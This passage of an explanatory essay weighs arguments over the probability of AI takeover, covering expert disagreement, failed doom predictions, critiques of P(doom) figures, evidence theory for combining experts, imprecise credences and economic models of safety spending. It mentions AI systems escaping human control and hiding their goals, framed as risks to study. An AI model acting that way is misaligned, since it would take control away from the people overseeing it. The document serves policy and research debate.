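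There is some evidence that the two sides agree about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The disagreements were mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, Roman Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun agree about the state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure. The evidence is limited because the guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts and language models did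 the sorting, although two people checked the extracted reasoning for thirty speakers.

A correct prediction also deserves little credit if other people had already made it. Some supporters of MIRI say that it foresaw how AI systems would exploit badly specified goals. A commenter under the repost replied that researchers had seen this happen by 1998, before MIRI existed. They trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

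None of this makes takeover improbable. Nobody had seen the far side of the Moon until 1959, but an astronomer in 1900 could be nearly sure that it had craters, because the near side was covered with them. She could also reject the claim that it had a railway, though she couldn't test that either. The probability of each claim depended on the rest of her knowledge. Someone who gives takeover a very low credence therefore needs a reason other than the lack of a test.

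The symmetry is less helpful to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. An astronomer who is 99% sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky next month, and it is fair to ask for similar predictions from anyone who understands AI well enough to be 99% sure. They usually answer that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within the hour, though nobody can say in which minute. That is true, but physicists have tested the law of decay on enormous numbers of atoms, while nobody has tested a law about what superintelligent systems do. A person who puts takeover at 10% claims much less knowledge, so it is fair to expect fewer predictions from them.

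### Earlier predictions of doom

Many sceptics base their low starting probability on history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) asks why so many people are always convinced that technology will soon destroy civilisation, and suggests that these predictions spread through society in similar ways. If a process keeps producing false alarms, its next alarm deserves less attention. But Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

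A long record of failure doesn't by itself justify a tiny probability. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next case will be a success after *n* failures and no successes:

chance of success = 1 / (*n* + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, after 20 failed predictions of doom, the chance that the next one is right is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The chance falls to 0.1% only after 998 failures. The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that someone who had seen none of them would consider every success rate equally likely. Sceptics can reasonably reject the second assumption, since few people would start by giving the end of the world even odds. But then their low figure comes mostly from their replacement assumption and only partly from the record of failed predictions.

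The cases are also quite different from each other. Some Victorian doctors feared that railway travel could drive passengers mad, a much smaller harm than human extinction. In 2008 a few people warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists examined the idea and rejected it. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers would misread the new year, and the disruption was small partly because they had spent years repairing the software. Counting only predictions of extinction that many of the technology's own builders take seriously leaves very few cases.

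Survival is also hard to use as evidence because, if an earlier prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Smaller disasters do leave survivors, so sceptics can fairly say that no new technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, which is some evidence that people learn to manage dangerous inventions. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no earlier invention could make its own plans.

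Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, illustrates the problem with a story about a fraudulent investment scheme. Its spokesperson tells people to ignore abstract theories and look at the results, since everyone who invested has got back 144% of their money two years later. The results are real, but the scheme will still collapse. Good behaviour so far is a guide to the future only if whatever produces it will continue. However, the comparison makes Yudkowsky's case look stronger than it is, because investors have seen many such schemes fail and simple arithmetic shows why they must, while the theory that friendly AI systems will turn dangerous has no comparable record.

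### Critics of the premises

Other critics focus less on testing than on the assumptions behind the takeover argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026, *AI and Ethics*) examined these assumptions in academic writing about AI escaping human control, reviewing 81 relevant papers from a September 2024 search of two large databases. Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor that would one day beat humanity, and moved quickly from existing systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a vaguely defined AI that would equal or surpass people. Probability estimates were common, and Bareis and colleagues think they make speculation look precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics that AI development depends on.

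Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. They judge takeover scenarios to be mostly "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones of the present. They object that these scenarios already influence policy. In 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament. They also argue that large AI companies promote the idea of AGI to raise their own value. The political scientist Milton Mueller calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

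The review is better evidence of how well academic papers argue than of what will happen, because a badly argued conclusion can still be true. It also left out books and blogs, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such unreviewed writing dominates the debate. Their complaint about missing background conditions is more useful, because a shortage of chips or electricity could stop AI before it became dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few authors they praise, argues that slowing hardware progress and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

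In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) raises a version of this doubt that takes account of AI's rapid progress since the review's search. He describes how OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He is impressed, but he denies that such results show AI can keep improving itself without people. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software and even get better at rewriting it, but they do so within a framework humans designed and towards goals humans set. Klainerman compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory. Biologists have made many of the components over seventy years, but they still can't assemble them into a self-sustaining cell. He also asks what score an AI system could have maximised to discover calculus or the theory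 of evolution.

His scepticism has the advantage of being testable. He expects humans to remain responsible for major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future, and he will clearly be wrong if AI systems start to supply them. Even if he is right, takeover might not require runaway self-improvement. Irving's list of the skills an AI system would need includes hacking, persuasion and planning, but not inventing a new branch of science. Human researchers could also build dangerous systems themselves, one improvement at a time. Klainerman worries more about people using AI to concentrate power or manipulate others, though he agrees that failures of control matter too.

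### Who has to prove what

Sceptics also answer the symmetry argument by arguing that, even if neither side can test its theory, only one side is asking for large sacrifices. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which might delay new medicines and would restrict what companies and scientists may do. Klainerman says that those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how it would work. On this view, people who ask others for large sacrifices should have to give evidence, while people who want to carry on as before should not have to prove that nothing will go wrong. Otherwise, anyone could demand sacrifices by describing a terrible enough disaster that nobody can rule out.

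The rule is sensible, but it only covers decisions. A court acquits a defendant when the evidence falls short of proof, even if the judge thinks it 60% likely that he did it. Similarly, a government could decide that the case for a ban is too weak while its advisers put the chance of takeover at 5%. People who say that doom is unproven have given a reason not to act on it yet, but not a reason to believe that its probability is 0.1%.

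Doing nothing is also not clearly the cautious choice. A company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, because patients would bear the harm. Companies that build very capable AI systems would expose everyone to whatever risk there is, and Klainerman himself finds it paradoxical that the leading ones warn of losing control while racing ahead. The standard of proof should probably depend on what is being proposed. A worldwide halt would cost a great deal and needs strong evidence, whereas a grant to study whether AI systems hide their goals costs little and might help produce some of the evidence that critics say is missing.

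## The view that no single probability is warranted

People who worry about AI takeover and people who doubt it usually both give a probability, such as 50% or one in 100,000. Some critics think the evidence is too thin to support any single number, high or low. Some of these critics want governments to leave such figures out of policy, while others would replace them with mathematics that shows how much of an estimate reflects ignorance.

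### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for leaving the figures out of policy decisions in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their standard is partly political. A government has to give people reasons when it limits what they may do, whereas someone predicting a horse race owes nobody an explanation. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly because of a 10% risk, those companies can fairly ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could answer in only three ways.

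A forecaster could base her estimate on past frequencies, but then she has to choose a reference class. For car accidents, a different choice might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough to set a premium. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

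A forecaster could instead model how a takeover would happen. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids this way, although nobody has observed a very large impact. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how quickly impacts become rarer as asteroids get bigger. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. AI has no comparable physics. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

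That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, and found the kind of speculation that anyone might produce. One example was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from superforecasters.

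Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record can't settle whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. By their calculation, exposing her mistake would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Forecasters who go too low face a much harsher penalty. Under the first rule, anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens can never recover, so someone who is unsure has a reason to choose a figure near the top of her range.

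This is a strong argument that overestimates could go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that people actually overestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people do, because those who already worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and should have to defend them.

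Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a probability causing confusion in politics is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist about AI because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But the example also supports using numbers, because if Khan had only said she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how differently she understood the word.

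### What refusing a number leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader who commented on the essay questioned how they could be so confident about what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They prefer policies that would do some good under a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk turned out to be high.

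People who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and their actions imply a range for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe whose harm a government puts at $1 trillion. If the government goes by expected value, it should turn the safeguard down only if the probability of the catastrophe is below 0.1%. An official who turns it down has acted as if the probability were in that range, even if she sincerely says she has none in mind.

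This reply is right, but it yields much less than a P(doom), because buying the safeguard is consistent with a probability of 0.2% and with one of 90%. The official needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 0.1%. She still has to give reasons for that judgment, but she may be able to defend it in public when she couldn't defend any exact figure.

Another reader objected that any single figure depends on the precautions assumed. If people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. Scientists can calculate the asteroid risk if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. A funder needs to know how much a grant would change the risk, which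 she can't learn from a P(doom) of 10%.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford raises a more practical objection in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He argues that many forecasts have little to do with the future. People make them as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even a forecast meant to help with a decision can be accurate but useless. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. The forecast may have been right, but much of the demand was for laptops and games consoles, which the company didn't make. Harford therefore doubts that the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI or preventing it from killing everyone.

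The mainframe story shows that a number isn't enough, and few people who publish a P(doom) would deny that. Still, a company that expected demand to collapse would have planned differently from one that expected it to grow, whatever form the machines took. But Harford is right that people can learn very little from exchanging numbers, because two people who say 10% may have different outcomes in mind and would then fund different research.

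### Belief and Plausibility

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that a P(doom) makes uncertainty look like risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that, with the most advanced AI, people may not be able to imagine all the events that matter, let alone assign each a probability.

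In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes to measure this ignorance. He uses evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and explains it with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

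- Belief is the weight of evidence for a star. You know of one side with a star, so it is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after you remove the weight of evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- An ordinary estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen. If you looked at every side, both numbers would equal the probability.

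Lohn writes this kind of judgement as a triplet that adds up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Evidence for an event is counted separately from evidence against it. In a murder trial, for example, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man, the jury has a Belief of 0.8 that he is guilty but a Belief of 0 that he is innocent. If the witness is unreliable, the accusation is not evidence either way, so the remaining 0.2 is ignorance and the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

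To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the certainty for by the sum of the certainty for and the certainty against:

probability = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. Suppose an expert puts the probability of extinction from AI at 25%. She may mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if she thinks she knows everything relevant and the rest is chance, which makes the Plausibility of extinction 0.25. Or she may mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if she has almost no evidence either way, which makes the Plausibility 0.997. She may even mean [0.25, 0, 0.75] if she says "probability" but is reporting her Belief.

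The difference could help a funder decide what to fund. If the expert means the first triplet, studies of whether the danger is real would add little, and the money should go to prevention. If she means the second, almost everything is still unknown, and research that produces evidence could be very valuable. But the funder couldn't calculate a budget from the second triplet, because a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% would justify very different amounts.

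The formula doesn't solve that problem either, because it ignores the third number. When an expert has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives a probability of 100%. In the triplet that is almost all ignorance, raising the certainty in favor from 0.001 to 0.003 would double the probability from 25% to 50%. Dividing the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50% even before that change. The die's 1/3 also depends on assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, and an even division would give 5/12.

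Lohn also shows that two groups could assign very different probabilities to catastrophe while having the same evidence for it. He uses figures of 25% for the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project and 0.1% for the sceptical group. The worried group's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and would disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown.

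This is possible, but Lohn himself thinks the groups probably differed over the case for catastrophe too. The worried group gave weight to past cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, whereas the sceptics expected big changes to come slowly. Nobody asked either group for triplets. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that this will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

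### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining them, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If both experts are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
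- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

Two popular rules deal with the conflict differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. It treats the experts as independent sources, and here it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for someone who starts from even odds. Relative to even odds, each estimate is evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had instead started from 1% and separately found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the same two figures would combine to about 81%. An analyst who knows only the final figures can't tell which of these results is right.

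Experts may also know less than they think. Lohn tries giving each of them a reliability of 30%, which changes their triplets to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The part that both experts leave undecided is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the conflict shrinks to about 0.03, so the choice of rule hardly matters. If the experts have read the same articles, however, they aren't independent, and multiplying their figures would count the shared evidence twice. For such cases Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, a method related to averaging, which multiplies the two experts' figures for each part, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1.

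| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Each is 30% reliable and they share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

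The same two opinions thus produce a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the analyst's assumptions. A funder could use the table to see which assumption matters most and then ask the experts about it, but she shouldn't treat any single row as a measurement.

Dempster's rule is particularly risky when experts disagree strongly, and *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) notes that it can then give counterintuitive results. Suppose one expert gives 99% to humans staying in control and 1% to a gradual loss of influence, while another gives 99% to a violent takeover and 1% to a gradual loss. Dempster's rule assigns a probability of 100% to the gradual loss because it is the only outcome both experts allow, although both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would assign almost all the weight to "unknown", which is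 a much better description of what we can conclude from the two experts.

Some experimental evidence favours Yager's rule when the aim is to keep disagreement visible. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) compared the two rules in image-recognition systems, using pictures that people had labelled differently. As human disagreement rose, the gap between Belief and Plausibility widened from 0.008 to 0.043 under Yager's rule but only from 0.002 to 0.005 under Dempster's. The two rules ranked the images almost equally well. This result supports the general point about the rules, but a test on pictures with many human labels does not show that anyone can sensibly fill in a triplet about extinction.

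Lohn accepts that the variety of results is an important weakness. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. But it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true. He doesn't promise greater accuracy, and recommends the method mainly because it helps people think and talk about risk more clearly.

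### A set of probabilities instead of one

An imprecise credence is a set of ordinary probabilities rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this set as a committee in one person's head. Each member has a precise credence that fits the evidence, and the whole committee represents the person's state of belief.

Suppose you have watched a hundred tosses of a coin, and about half came up heads. A second coin is bent, but you haven't seen how. If you had to give a single number for the chance of heads, you would probably say 50% for both coins. With imprecise credences, you can give 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second.

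Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can represent this difference by how much new evidence would change each probability. One more head would hardly change the 50% for the tested coin, but it might raise the probability for the untested coin from 50% to 67%. Two people who give the same probability of takeover could likewise show how well supported their estimates are by saying how much new evidence would change them. This describes the evidence well, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, as many people do.

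Imprecision becomes a practical problem when committee members would make different choices. Suppose the members of a funder's committee put the chance that takeover is a real danger at anything from 1% to 20%. She can pay for research on controlling AI systems, for work on harms that AI is already causing, or for both through a split grant that loses a little to extra paperwork. The benefits below are invented, in the units she uses to measure good.

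| Grant | Benefit if the danger is real | Benefit if it isn't | Expected benefit at 1% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control research | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Present harms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Split | 21 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 |

Committee members who put the probability of takeover below 10% prefer to fund work on present harms, and those who put it above 10% prefer control research. The funder is undecided, which is different from thinking that the two are equally good. A person with a precise credence of 10% would consider them equal, so raising the benefit of present-harms work from 4 to 4.1 would lead her to choose it. The committee would still be divided after that change, because the members at 20% would still prefer control research.

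### Rules for a divided committee

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for such cases. They treat the three grants very differently.

| Rule | How it works | Grants it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Choose the grant with the highest minimum expected benefit | Present harms |
| Best case | Choose the grant with the highest maximum expected benefit | Control research |
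| Interval dominance | Reject a grant only if its maximum is below another's minimum | All three |
| Maximality | Reject a grant only if every member prefers the same alternative | All three |
| E-admissibility, or the liberal rule | Allow a grant only if at least one member ranks it first | Control research or present harms |

The first two rules always give the funder an answer, but it depends on which end of the range she uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same choice for regulators, who can use the upper end of a harm's probability range to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary requirements. Regulators can't work out mathematically which end to use.

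Planning for the worst case favours work on present harms here because the funder is considering only the benefit of her own grant, and the worst case for control research is that there was nothing to control. The result changes if she considers the state of the whole world and a real danger would mean a loss of 1,000 units before any benefit from her grant. The worst case for every grant is then a 20% chance of that loss. Control research leaves an expected loss of 192, compared with 195 for the split and 196 for present harms, so planning for the worst case now favours control research. Anyone who recommends planning for the worst case should therefore specify whether they mean the worst case for the grant's benefit or for the world.

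Troffaes has another doubt about the worst-case rule. In his example, a coin's probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, and the rule chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, even though no single probability in that range would make it the best of the six bets on offer. The rule also usually selects just one option when the funder knows nothing, whereas the last three rules in the table leave more options open the less people know.

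Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds the maximality rule attractive because it doesn't impose a preference where the committee has none. However, the rule allows the split grant, which no member would choose. It can also leave people undecided about almost everything. Mogensen compares a charity that grants wishes to sick children, at about $7,500 each, with one that saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by providing mosquito nets. The second looks much better, but saving lives may affect population and politics for centuries in ways nobody can predict. If those effects matter most, a committee that takes them seriously could be divided even here.

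A funder who follows maximality or the liberal rule can discard clearly worse grants. Her credences don't require her to choose any particular one of the rest, so she needs some other reason, such as which team she trusts most or which grant she could most easily stop.

She should also consider her grants together. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin about which you know nothing. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other swaps heads and tails. Committee members disagree about each bet, so a permissive rule may let you refuse both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga concluded that credences should be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that conclusion, because some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets, and a bad rule for choosing wouldn't show that the description of belief was wrong. A funder who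 judges grants one at a time could make a similar mistake. The committee may be divided about a grant that is useful only if AI progress is fast and about another that is useful only if it is slow, even though the pair is clearly worth funding.

The range can also help her decide which research to fund. Her choice between control research and present harms depends on whether the danger has a probability above 10%. A result more than 11 times as likely if the danger is real would raise even the member at 1% above 10%. A result more than 2.25 times as likely if it isn't real would lower the member at 20% below 10%. Either result would end the deadlock without anyone agreeing on a single figure.

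If the committee's credences cover the whole range from 0% to 100%, no evidence can narrow that range. Members at 0% or 100% never change their credences, and after the others update by Bayes' rule, their credences again cover the whole range. Some philosophers conclude that total ignorance is never a reasonable state of belief, and others would remove members whose credences fit the new evidence very badly. In practice, a funder who wants to learn from research has to exclude some credences before she starts. She may not be able to say exactly where the range should end, but she would have to justify the limits she chose, much as Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to justify a single number.

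## The case for concentrating research money on loss of control

Someone who can't say whether the chance of an AI takeover is 1% or 20% may still think that research on preventing one should take priority. The usual argument has four premises: permanently losing control of AI would do vast harm, few people work on preventing it, research can make it less likely, and that research is useful only if it is done beforehand.

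Funders in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited money, compare causes by importance, neglect and tractability. In other words, they ask how much is at stake, how few people already work on it, and how much difference more work would make. The answers all affect a grant's expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a grant does nothing except lower the risk of a catastrophe, the sum is simple:

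expected benefit = fall in probability × size of the loss

A grant that lowered the risk of human extinction from 1% to 0.99% would save, on average, 800,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

The evidence for neglect is fairly weak. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, quotes an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can choose its most promising questions. But plenty of safety research has nothing to do with takeover, and a field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. The economist Charles Jones gives a better reason to expect too little research, according to Gilson (2026). Each AI company thinks its rivals will race ahead even if it slows down, so it races too. A more careful company would pay the whole cost itself,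 while everyone shared the benefit.

How urgent the research is depends on how AI fails. If AI systems cause serious but survivable accidents first, as Carlsmith expects, researchers can learn from them. Funding might even achieve more after those accidents, because researchers would know what kind of system they had to control. If the first serious failure is final, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it will be too late to fund the research afterward.

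### Counting only people alive today

When US government agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 per person that the US economy produces in a year.

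In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) thinks that spending 5–10% of income a year to reduce the risk could be appropriate if the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount.

No one can buy complete safety, so Jones also models how much risk the money would remove. In his model, an average American lives through a dangerous period of ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. Until then, she divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk, which depends on her spending *x*:

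risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if she spends nothing, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. She should stop when the next dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, δ is the remaining risk, and *V* is the value of the rest of her life, about 180 times her annual consumption. With what Jones considers cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 1.8% of her income.

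His full model gives much higher figures. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. It puts no value on future generations.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
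| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Spending is five times less effective | 0 |

When spending is more effective, the best amount to spend can be lower, because less is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

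However, the baseline level of spending would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. By Jones's calculation, this would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the cost of only one of the ten years. If it included all ten, the baseline inputs and most of the simulated cases would justify no spending. A risk of 10% would then justify the 15.8%, and a risk of 5% would justify the 8.3%. The same correction lowers the rule of thumb from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year in the United States.

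The corrected baseline gives zero largely because it assumes that spending a year's entire US output, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The first few billion dollars of research might reduce the risk far more per dollar. A $10 billion programme would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9997%, even counting only the 340 million people in the United States. This is a strong argument for spending billions on research, though not for spending a tenth of the economy. That threshold applies to a rich country's government, and a charity that can save a child's life for a few thousand dollars should require a much larger reduction per dollar.

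Growiec and Prettner's result is higher still. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that even at Yann LeCun's low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But their calculation assumes that this money buys complete safety, so it gives an upper limit on what safety is worth and doesn't show what research can achieve. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that calculations like these assume misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A funder who doubts this can use a lower probability of catastrophe, as long as her estimate doesn't already include that doubt.

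Counting only present lives can also favour building risky AI. In a talk in November 2025, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10% annual economic growth. The answer was 33% for people who still value extra consumption highly when they are rich, and 2% or less for more cautious people. The figure for cautious people rose to about 25% if AI also halved death rates, because someone who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose. So someone who cares only about people alive today may want a lot of safety research and still oppose a long delay.

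### Adding future generations

These calculations leave out everyone not yet born, and many people who want to fund research on takeover first think future generations matter most. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, ten quadrillion people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one trillionth would save 10,000 of them on average, so almost any other use of the money looks trivial.

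The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this reasoning works badly for the people who are most worried. Suppose every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving the first *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

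The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a funder removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. Nobody can reach a later century without surviving this one, so the value of the whole future rises in the same proportion, by *fr*/(1 − *r*). The gain is therefore:

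*fr*/(1 − *r*) × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* has cancelled out. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a risk of 2%. When the danger is greater, the funder has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. Even if she removed all of this century's risk, she would gain only one century of value.

Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth half a century. If every century is instead worth the same, but the funder could remove a tenth of the risk in all of them at once, she would gain five-ninths of a century, so neither assumption makes the gain astronomical.

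The best reply is that the risk may be high now and very low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies that can destroy them, and that survivors become much safer. Thorstad gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives. She should do a great deal to lower that risk. If the danger lasted all year, she would almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time she had.

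If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the future after it is worth *S*, the gain becomes:

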